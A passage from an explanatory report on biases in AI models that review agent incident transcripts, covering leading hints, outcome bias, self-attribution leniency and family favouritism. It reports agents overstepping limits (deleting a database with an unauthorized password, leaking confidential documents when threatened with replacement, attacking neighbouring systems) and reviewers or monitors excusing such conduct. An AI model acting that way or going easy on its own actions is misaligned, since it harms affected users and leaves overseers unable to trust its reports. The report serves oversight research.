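All four models are also out of date, and stronger models tend to be more consistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32 percent of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7 percent from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

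Wording may matter less when a written rule settles the case. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models a legal case from an earlier experiment on human judges. The judges had tended to favour a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant, and the models followed the law more closely. This is encouraging for questions such as whether an agent broke an explicit ban, but the experiment varied the defendant and the precedent, not the question.

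### Telling the reviewer the answer

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) used real agent transcripts to test whether reviewers that can inspect the evidence for themselves resist misleading hints. Four reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether an agent had completed its task. The reviewers could run code, query databases and open the files the agent had left behind. Each task had an automatic check, so the researchers knew the right answer.

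The reviewers judged each transcript three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers then repeated the reviews with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the reviewer and the type of task.

In one case an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The reviewer confirmed that all 200 had arrived, and it passed the run. With the added sentence, it again confirmed all 200 rows but failed the run. The two Claude models' harmful changes usually followed this pattern. In 67 percent of Sonnet's and 75 percent of Opus's, the reviewer investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. A panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, made these classifications,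 so the percentages are approximate.

Saying that a fault was present had a much larger effect than asking for a check. Confident wording had more effect than tentative wording, and an expert's opinion had more effect than another model's. Even a remark from someone who said they had "only skimmed" the transcript overturned about one correct verdict in ten. For an incident review, this suggests that the prompt "Check whether the agent broke a rule" is much safer than "The security team found that the agent broke a rule. Review the transcript."

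On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. The exception was a set of programming tasks, where the transcripts often included passing tests. An investigator who starts from an accusation may therefore get a review that is too harsh, even though the reviewers in the Hugging Face case were too lenient.

These verdicts were about whether a task was finished, which a program can check. A reviewer judging intent has fewer hard facts to rely on, so hints might well have more effect, but the experiment does not establish that.

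Brown and colleagues also tried several remedies on Sonnet 4.6. Warning it not to rely on earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts it overturned from 18 to 5 percent. Requiring it to cite evidence cut the share only to 16 percent, which makes sense if the reviewer usually has the right evidence already. But when the first verdict was wrong, and the added sentence was therefore true, the warning also cut the share of errors corrected from 30 to 12 percent. Only about a third of the corrections the researchers examined came from better investigation, so many of the corrections lost were probably cases where deference happened to give the right answer.

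The question itself can also contain the suggestion. "Why did the agent ignore the ban?" assumes that it did. *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the evidence fixed, varies whether a factual question names the right answer or a wrong one, and finds that models answer inconsistently. For judgements of conduct, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues on the same Reddit forum. Models given opposing accounts of a dispute affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. If an investigator tells a reviewer which side to take, the reviewer may agree just as easily with either one.

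### Knowing how it ended

Incident reviewers nearly always know that something went wrong, and this knowledge can bias people in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 with medical decisions. In one story, a patient has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and add five years to the patient's life expectancy, but it might be fatal. The physician operates. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, asked participants to rate this decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 when the patient survived and 0.88 when the patient died. The survey gave the operation an 8 percent death rate in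 the version where the patient survived and 2 percent in the version where the patient died, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating. The original experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias with 692.

The evidence on models is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely an outcome was, then were told that it had happened and asked to set that aside and reconstruct their original estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates the second time, the opposite of hindsight bias. Dropping the instruction to set the outcome aside raised estimates slightly, by 3.9 points for Sonnet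 and 0.9 for one version of Gemini.

Estimating the chance of an everyday event is very different from assigning blame. A 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues, cited in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), tested something closer to blame. When models judged legal responsibility, hindsight affected them much more than it affected people. Newer models may do better, or hindsight may affect judgements of blame more than estimates of probability.

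Nakayashiki's own experiment tested what lessons models draw from bad luck. In 256 invented tasks, an agent chose the more reliable of two tools, and the tool failed by chance. A model, one of eleven current ones tested, then wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model read that lesson along with the full record of both tools and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could indicate a real fault, so switching tools was not clearly wrong.

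The instructions for writing the lesson also mattered. In the standard version, the prompt for failures asked for recovery procedures. A neutral prompt, which let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1 percent. Incident reviews usually end with recommendations, and a reviewer that has to recommend something may find fault with a sound decision.

None of these experiments asked a model to rate the same decision by an agent after both a good and a bad outcome. An investigator could do this with the deleted customer database from the first section. In one version, the company restores everything from a backup within an hour, and in the other the data is gone. The severity rating should differ, but the agent used the same unauthorized password in both. If the reviewer called using the password a violation only when the data was lost, that would be outcome bias.

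### Flip rate and net shift

In a hypothetical example, an investigator asks a reviewer two questions about each of 50 transcripts, in separate sessions. The reviewer calls 18 transcripts misaligned when asked question A and 11 when asked question B.

| | Misaligned under B | Not misaligned under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned under A | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Not misaligned under A | 2 | 30 | 32 |
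| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

Nine transcripts lost the label "misaligned" when the question changed from A to B, and two gained it. The flip rate is (9 + 2) / 50 = 22 percent. The net shift is (9 − 2) / 50 = 14 percentage points, from 36 percent labeled misaligned under question A to 22 percent under question B.

The two measures differ because flips in opposite directions add to the flip rate but cancel out in the net shift. If six verdicts had changed one way and five the other, the flip rate would still be 22 percent, but the net shift would be only 2 points. The flip rate matters most to someone who needs the right verdict on one transcript, while the net shift matters more to someone estimating how common misalignment is.

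The exact McNemar test checks whether the net shift could be due to chance. It ignores the 39 transcripts whose verdict stayed the same. If the wording had no systematic effect, each of the 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least nine going in the observed direction would be (55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048, or about 0.033. Doubling this to include equally large imbalances in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.065.

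This result is suggestive but just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and 50 transcripts are too few to settle the matter. With 100 transcripts and the same proportions, 18 changes one way and four the other, p would be about 0.004. The p-value also depends on the number of opposing changes. If seven transcripts had lost the label and none had gained it, the net shift would still be 14 points, but p would be about 0.016.

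The test assumes the transcripts are independent. Fifty transcripts from agents that copied one another's plans, as many did in the Hugging Face attack, might contain only a handful of distinct cases. If so, the true uncertainty would be much larger than the p-value suggests. The investigator should also ask question A twice to see how much of the 22 percent is ordinary randomness.

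## Models judging an action as their own

A verdict can also change when the evidence and question stay the same but the layout of the conversation differs. One example is self-attribution bias, in which a model judges an action more leniently when it is presented as the model's own.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which hidden markers label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. User turns hold instructions and pasted documents, and assistant turns normally hold what the model wrote earlier. The model has little besides these labels to tell its own words from other people's. The labels can be wrong, because developers can fill an assistant turn with text from any source, a technique called prefilling.

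In the deleted-database example, an investigator could ask a model to rate the agent's command in three ways. They could open a fresh session, paste the command into a user turn and ask how risky it is. They could continue the agent's own session, where the command is already in an earlier assistant turn, and ask the question in the next turn. Or they could rerun the task with an instruction to act and rate the action in a single reply, so that the command and the rating are in the same assistant turn.

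*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these three placements, with the fresh session as the baseline. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in an assistant turn.

### Code patches and risky clicks

Two of the tasks involved code. In one, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. In the other, they planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed this advice, then asked models to rate each patch's security and decide whether to approve it.

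The other main tasks involved tool use. One set had 200 ready-made situations, half involving phishing or scam emails. The second was a simulation in which an email assistant, threatened with replacement, could send confidential documents to outsiders. The paper says it covers ten models but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They include Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all well behind current models.

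For correctness, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh session, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same turn. It therefore misranked about one pair in a hundred in a fresh session and about one in nine when the patch and rating shared a turn.

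The score fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches, where accuracy mattered most, more than its ratings of working ones. If it had raised all of them equally, a developer could have corrected for the bias by requiring a higher rating.

In one of the security settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted advice when the layout presented the patch as the model's own. For tool use, an earlier workshop version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models typically rated clicking a phishing link 20 percent less risky after the researchers forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

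Some individual ratings moved much further. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh session, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were 5 to 10 times as common towards leniency as towards severity.

That ratio probably overstates the bias somewhat. A rating that starts at 9 or 10 has almost no room to rise, so random variation alone would produce more large drops than large increases. The researchers could measure this effect by asking for the baseline rating twice. In the computer-use tasks, the baseline question was also about a hypothetical action, while the other questions were about an action already taken, so the timing changed along with the apparent author. Neither problem affects the result on correctness, where tests showed which patches worked.

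### Where the action sits, who the prompt names and who wrote it

A continued session differs from a fresh one in several ways at once. The action is in an assistant turn, the question usually says "you", and the model actually produced the action.

Khullar and colleagues tested the wording separately by leaving insecure patches in a user turn and changing only the stated author. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Ratings fell much further when the model assessed a patch it had just written in its own turn.

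Later experiments suggest that a stated author does have a small effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas. Each set contained 20 sentences that a model had picked from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognize. All ten models gave higher scores to sets labelled "your own selection" than to sets labelled as another model's. Scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whichever model had made the selection.

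The two findings differ less than they seem to. A gap of 0.4 on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7 percent of the range, and half a point on a 0-to-10 scale is 5 percent. Story ideas also have no right answer, so a label can probably influence their scores more than it can influence scores for a security flaw.

Labels can also make an argument more persuasive. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against an answer they had given. Telling them that the argument came from their own earlier session raised the rate at which they changed their answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. Their answers about the generic agent predicted their own behaviour at least as accurately, so an investigator loses little by leaving out "you".

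Assigning the reviewer a role has a larger effect. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, gave six models 200 invented, deliberately ambiguous failures and asked whether the agent or its circumstances were to blame. The system prompt cast the model as either the agent reflecting on its own work or an outside auditor.

In 100 failures involving a human user, GPT-5 switched from blaming circumstances to blaming the agent 22 times when it became the auditor, and switched the other way once. GPT-5.1 switched only six times, five of them in the expected direction, which is too few to rule out chance. It blamed the agent in the other 94 cases whichever role it had, which left little room for a bias to show. When the failures involved two agents working together, GPT-5.1 switched 26 times, 23 of them in the expected direction.

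The remaining factor is whether the model wrote the text. In Khullar and colleagues' coding tasks, the bias was strong when a model rated its own patch and often disappeared when the researchers placed another model's patch in the same assistant turn. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both of the arrangements that had lowered GPT-5's own score. The researchers also had each model rate the others' patches, and the largest shifts generally occurred when a model judged its own, which makes it less likely that Sonnet 4 was simply a steadier judge. The layout therefore seems to matter mainly when the model wrote the text itself.

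This pattern did not hold everywhere. The models had not written any of the 200 ready-made computer-use situations, yet their ratings still shifted noticeably. With ready-made essays, seven of ten models shifted the other way, judging the essays more harshly when the layout presented them as the model's own. These figures come from the paper's ranking of models by average shift, although its text describes leniency as the more common result for essays.

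### Errors that models leave alone

The strongest independent support comes from mathematics and logic puzzles. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same step in an outside message, such as a user turn, a tool result or a block of stored notes. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these outside placements made the model point out the error significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

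Repetition did not explain the improvement. When the researchers repeated the false step inside the model's own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B pointed it out only 6.7 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. The model identified 17 percent of the errors when simply asked to audit its reasoning, and warning it that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered this to 3 percent. Moving the error to the stored notes raised it to 70 percent.

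Chen and colleagues explain this by "addressability". Training gives models much practice in responding to what other people say, but little in singling out and rejecting a sentence of their own. The models often still reached the right answer without mentioning the false step. This omission is a serious problem for an incident review because the investigator needs the error named.

These models had not written the false steps, so position had a large effect without real authorship, contrary to most of Khullar and colleagues' coding results. The findings can both be right, since naming an error is a different task from rating a patch. Chen and colleagues also tested mostly older models, on only 30 problems per combination, and chose problems where the model had already let the error pass. A model that readily finds its own errors has less to gain from a change in position. DeepSeek-R1, a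 reasoning model, caught all the errors in every arrangement.

### Recognition and commitment

Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognize their own output and that having produced it acts as a commitment. They did not establish the mechanism, but other research makes both ideas plausible.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how confidently models predict the next word while reading various texts. Each of five models was more confident when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's responses to the same prompts. Placing the text in an assistant turn further increased the confidence of the model they examined most closely. The difference was almost absent in very small models and in versions that had not yet had chat training. Models evidently process their own text differently, but the experiment did not test whether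 they judge it more leniently.

The evidence that models stick to their earlier choices comes from simple factual questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a model for the latitude of a city, gave it advice from a supposed second model, and let it answer again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it could not see its first answer, and 13.1 percent when it could. The models also gave opposing advice more weight than it deserved. A model can therefore defend its earlier choice when nobody challenges it and give way too easily when someone does, which may be why Claude Opus 4.7 first claimed authorization and then conceded everything under a leading question.

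Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated risky code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. They suspect that when longer reasoning did weaken the bias, it was because the added text made the conversation look less like the model's own.

### What the experiments leave out

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They did not study long runs with many turns, or runs in which a summary replaces the older part of the transcript. They had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action without much prompting. They also excluded cases in which a model denied taking the action, so the computer-use results cover only cases in which the model accepted the action as its own.

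Such denials can be common. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed misaligned actions in assistant turns and then asked the model whether it had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing them 88 percent of the time. But the answers depended on more than authorship. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful programming runs than failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident also changed the answers. If an investigator makes a small formatting error when rebuilding an agent's session from logs, the model could therefore stop treating the actions as its own and give a different verdict.

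Apparent leniency may also arise because an agent close to its own mistake has trouble tracing it. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents belonging to different companies passed work along a chain and then tried to trace a fault. With six companies, GPT agents traced the fault correctly 6 percent of the time when it began in their own company and 37 percent when it began elsewhere. Accuracy depended on an agent's distance from the fault, so this gap may not reflect self-protection. In chains with no company boundaries, accuracy ranged from 5 to 98 percent with position alone.

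Tests of whole reviews show a smaller advantage for fresh sessions than the rating experiments might suggest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. A fresh session scored 28.6 percent on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7 percent.

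Song added the errors afterwards, so the model was not judging its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues' results would predict only a weak effect in that case. The study's records are also poor. Song had to discard one of the three runs of the original-session review because its findings could not be traced to the model's output. With that run included, the fresh session would have done significantly better than the original.

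### Continuing the session or starting a new one

Asking about an incident in the agent's original session is a different measurement from pasting the transcript into a fresh session and asking there, even with the same model and the same question. Suppose two companies' agents delete a database in the same way. One company asks its agent in the original session how serious the deletion was and reports 4 out of 10. The other asks in a fresh session and reports 8. Readers would conclude that the second agent behaved worse, but the scores might differ only because of where the question was asked.

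Because of this bias, investigators also need to test a follow-up question on actions by the model they plan to question. One that separates good conduct from bad almost perfectly on stored transcripts from other models may do much worse when they put it to a model about its own actions, as GPT-5's fall from 0.99 to about 0.9 shows.

A model's leniency toward itself in a continued session is also weak evidence of bad faith. Khullar and colleagues found this leniency in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, and they warn that it can look like a model colluding with itself.

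A fresh session removes the suggestion that the reviewer took the action, but the transcript still contains the agent's arguments. These can mislead even a reviewer that doesn't think it took the action, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly reading another model's transcripts when it made excuses for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it is unlikely to have made those errors by mistaking the actions for its own.

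Continuing the session can still be worthwhile, because the acting model may have information that an outside reader lacks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on five kinds of misconduct, including lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Qwen scored an AUROC of 0.776 when asked ordinary follow-up questions, while a more capable outside model reading the transcript scored 0.828. After being trained to answer questions about its own behaviour, Qwen scored 0.877 when it answered as the assistant and 0.907 when it answered as a separate "observer" that referred to the assistant in the third person. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored below 0.7.

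This suggests that the acting model's knowledge of itself is useful and that speaking as the author makes that knowledge harder to report. But the experiment covered one model and only 40 cases of cheating on programming tasks, and it scored yes-or-no answers, not explanations. Without the special training, the outside reader did better.

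## Whether models favour their own family

A developer that investigates its own agents usually has its own models read the transcripts. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed agents running on Sol. Even in a fresh session, the reviewer shares a developer and probably much of its training with the agent, so it may judge the agent more gently than an outsider would. Most research on this question covers summaries, test answers and code, because their quality is easier to check than a verdict on an incident.

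*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were each asked to choose the better of two news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. The models favoured their own summaries. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57 percent of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63 percent, a much smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave itself.

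The researchers also asked the models which summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90 percent of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. For instance, a model might both recognize and prefer its own text because its style is easy for the model to predict.

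### Preferring an answer because it is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked with an answer key or a program. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. In the mathematics comparisons where only one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6 percent of the time when it chose its own. On the other two tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81 and 89 percent.

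The researchers call this legitimate self-preference. Harmful self-preference occurs when a model picks its own wrong answer over a correct one:

harmful rate = (times it chose its own wrong answer) / (times its own answer was wrong and the other was right)

Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 86 percent in mathematics and 73 percent on factual questions. Larger models made fewer mistakes than smaller ones but generally defended their mistakes more often. The harmful rate is the more worrying figure for an investigator because people mostly commission incident reviews when an agent has done something wrong.

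But a high harmful rate doesn't show favouritism either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that it covers only questions the judge itself got wrong. Those questions are probably hard for it, so it might fall for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To correct for this, they looked for other models' wrong answers to the same question and had the judge compare each of those with the same correct answer:

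excess = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

In the study's version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1 percent, 20.0 percentage points higher than the figure of about 34 percent for other models' wrong answers. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore ordinary difficulty in telling right from wrong. The Qwen result is based on only 20 questions. The small Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers at a rate of 30.6 percent, which was 5.1 points lower than its rate for other models' wrong answers.

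Across 37,448 queries, the correction removed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured bias, and about half of the original findings lost statistical significance. It reversed the result for news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary if it was their own than if it was another model's. This reversal holds only if GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, correctly identified the inferior summary. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, including an excess of 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions.

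The correction could also hide family bias. Roytburg and colleagues chose the comparison answers because they were wrong, regardless of which model family produced them. If some came from the judge's own family and the judge favoured them, the subtraction would remove part of the family bias along with the effect of difficulty. A judge that favoured its own answers and its family's equally could have an excess near zero.

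The two teams also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. After applying the correction, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped inconsistently, and that Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they used it.

### Holding quality constant

For judge j and work of quality q, the formula for self-preference is:

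γⱼ = E[rating by j | j's own work, quality q] − E[rating by j | an unrelated model's work, quality q]

E stands for the average. Replacing "j's own work" with "work by another model in j's family" gives family bias. The hard part is finding a measure of q that doesn't depend on the judge.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three people rated every answer, and the same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers fitted a regression, given here without a term for the rating criterion:

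rating = aⱼ + bⱼ × human rating + γⱼ × own + λ × family + error

The constant aⱼ allows for a judge that gives high ratings to every model, and bⱼ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow those of the human raters. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 otherwise, while "family" is 1 for answers by other models in its family. If aⱼ is 0, bⱼ is 0.8 and γⱼ is 0.25, the judge would rate an unrelated model's answer of quality 0.5 at 0.40, and an equally good answer of its own at 0.65.

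The real effects were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale where most ratings lay between 0.9 and 1. A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, but it would probably change an incident verdict only in a borderline case.

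Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. If a model's answers are better in ways the raters missed, the regression counts the judge's higher scores for them as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with those of models from other families, so this problem is less likely to explain the whole effect.

### Different judges on the same answers

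Another approach, which needs no quality score, is to compare how different judges treat the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, so the study tested family bias alone.

The obvious calculation asks whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. This mixes bias with quality, because a judge from a strong family should prefer that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues instead asked whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the other three:

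lift = support from own-family judge − average support from the other judges

"Support" is the share of comparisons that a family wins, with ties counting as half. The table compares the two calculations. The last column uses the own-family judge's average support for the other families, which can be calculated because the four shares must add up to 200 percent.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Lift (points) | Obvious calculation (points) |
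|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Qwen and Yi favoured their own families equally. The obvious calculation makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral, because Qwen's answers were popular with every judge and Yi's were unpopular with the other judges.

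The average lift was 6.7 points, and adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the comparisons barely changed the result. Familiar wording may explain much of the lift. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word as text from other families, and accounting for this predictability shrank the association between family and verdict by 61 percent. If familiarity also matters in incident reviews, a reviewer might be more receptive to a related agent's written reasoning than to its bare commands, but this experiment didn't use agent transcripts.

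Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. The researchers scored those pairs as ties, which may have hidden some family bias. The models are several generations old, and the panel included none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Severity ratings need one more adjustment. In a head-to-head comparison, every judge has the same total amount of support to distribute, but one reviewer can rate all incidents as more serious than another does. Suppose companies A and B each have an incident, and each company's model reviews both. Write r_B(A) for the severity that B's reviewer gives to A's incident. The family effect is then:

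D = [r_B(A) − r_A(A)] − [r_B(B) − r_A(B)]

If A's reviewer gives A's incident 5 out of 10 and B's incident 7, while B's reviewer gives them 8 and 7, D is (8 − 5) − (7 − 7) = 3. If B's reviewer were one point harsher on everything, both brackets would increase by one and D would stay the same. Leniency by either reviewer towards its own company increases D, so a large D doesn't show which reviewer is partial. Reviewers from a third company would help to separate A's leniency from B's.

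### Accepting a correction

Another way to look for self-preference is to offer a model a valid correction to its own work. Guey and Bougault (2026) did this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using simple writing instructions such as using only capital letters or including a particular word. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that an edit fixed it. The model that had written the draft then decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family decided whether to accept it in a new one.

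Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3 percent of the valid fixes and fresh models rejected 20.4 percent, a gap of −5.1 points (95 percent confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). The experiment therefore found no sign that authors were more defensive, even though each draft was in the author's own earlier turn, a position that can make models more lenient when they rate code.

The choice of fresh models affected the gap. The authoring models in all four families rejected between 13.7 and 17.5 percent of fixes, but the fresh models' rate ranged from 8.8 percent for drafts by GPT-4o mini to 43.6 percent for drafts by Llama 3.3 70B. Without the 13 Llama drafts, the overall gap shrinks to about −0.9 points. A better design would have models from all the other families judge each draft.

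This experiment measures resistance to correction, which is related to leniency but narrower. A model could readily accept that it forgot to use capital letters and still deny that it had exceeded its authority. When authors rejected a fix, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were about flaws in the edit, and the other amounted to preferring the original. The stated reasons may not be the real ones.

### Nine Claude models on three transcripts

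In its September assessment, Anthropic took transcripts of real incidents involving Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, and cut each one just after a harmful decision. It then asked nine Claude models, including those three, whether the reasoning so far was biased.

Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript about 23 percent of the time, the lowest rate for that transcript. Its rate for the research model's transcript was also low, at about 37 percent, so self-protection alone does not explain its results. Opus 4.8, which had written none of the three transcripts, had about the same rate for the research model's transcript. Most of the other results were between 55 and 95 percent.

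Mythos 5 therefore seems unlikely to find fault with this kind of reasoning, whichever model produced it. It was also among the models least likely to acknowledge that the systems in these two transcripts were real. It may tend to accept a long argument it has just read, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to.

The 14-point difference could partly reflect self-protection, but the reasoning in the two transcripts also differs. The research model had at least tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic could estimate the effect of authorship by checking how much the other models' rates differed between the same two transcripts.

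Each transcript appeared in the conversation as the answering model's own earlier turns, so Mythos 5 may have defended the research model's actions because they looked like its own. Anthropic cautions that a model's answers about another model's actions may not match its answers about its own. Repeating the questions with the transcripts pasted into a user's message would help to distinguish general reluctance from a model's defence of actions that look like its own.

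Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 admitted bias close to 100 percent of the time on all three transcripts. Evidently, models can criticize other models in their own family. But these admissions, like Opus 4.7's confession, could also come from a tendency to agree with the questioner.

A model can also admit bias and still act badly. When Anthropic had Opus 5 take over the research model's run just before that model attacked neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never backed off. When asked right after that step, it nearly always agreed that the reasoning was biased. The admission rate therefore measures how willing a model is to criticize when asked, which is close to measuring leniency, but not how serious it thinks the conduct was.

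The comparison also used only Claude models, both as the nine judges and as the agents in all three transcripts. It would not reveal a bias shared by every Claude model, and it doesn't show how models from OpenAI or Google would judge agents from their own families.

### Names and reputations

Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by changing only the stated author. Panickssery and colleagues did this by swapping the labels on their summaries. On one of their two collections of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then each preferred the summary labelled as its own, though another author had written it. The swap made no clear difference for these models on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

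Naming a source can also bias a model against its supposed own side. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* describes an experiment where four models made 192,000 assessments of texts. The models agreed more than 90 percent of the time when the texts had no stated source. When the researchers added fictional sources to the same texts, agreement fell sharply. All four models, including China's DeepSeek, were biased against Chinese sources. In *AI evaluates texts without bias* (2025), the university adds that the models generally trusted human authors more than other AIs.

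Results were similarly mixed in a small code-review experiment. Three models chose between merging a piece of code and testing it first, with only the submitter's name changing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more cautious whenever the prompt named a submitter, but the increase was smallest for OpenAI's models. Names from Google's Gemma family changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. With English instructions, however, Qwen3.6-27B was least cautious with Claude models and most cautious with Qwen models. The extra caution towards Qwen names almost disappeared when the instructions were in Polish or Chinese.

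Merging code without testing it is a form of leniency, but the models in these experiments were reacting to the reputation of names they had learned about, not to work they recognized. An investigator can often remove this influence by deleting the agent's name from the transcript, though that would not remove a preference for familiar wording.

### News about a model's developer

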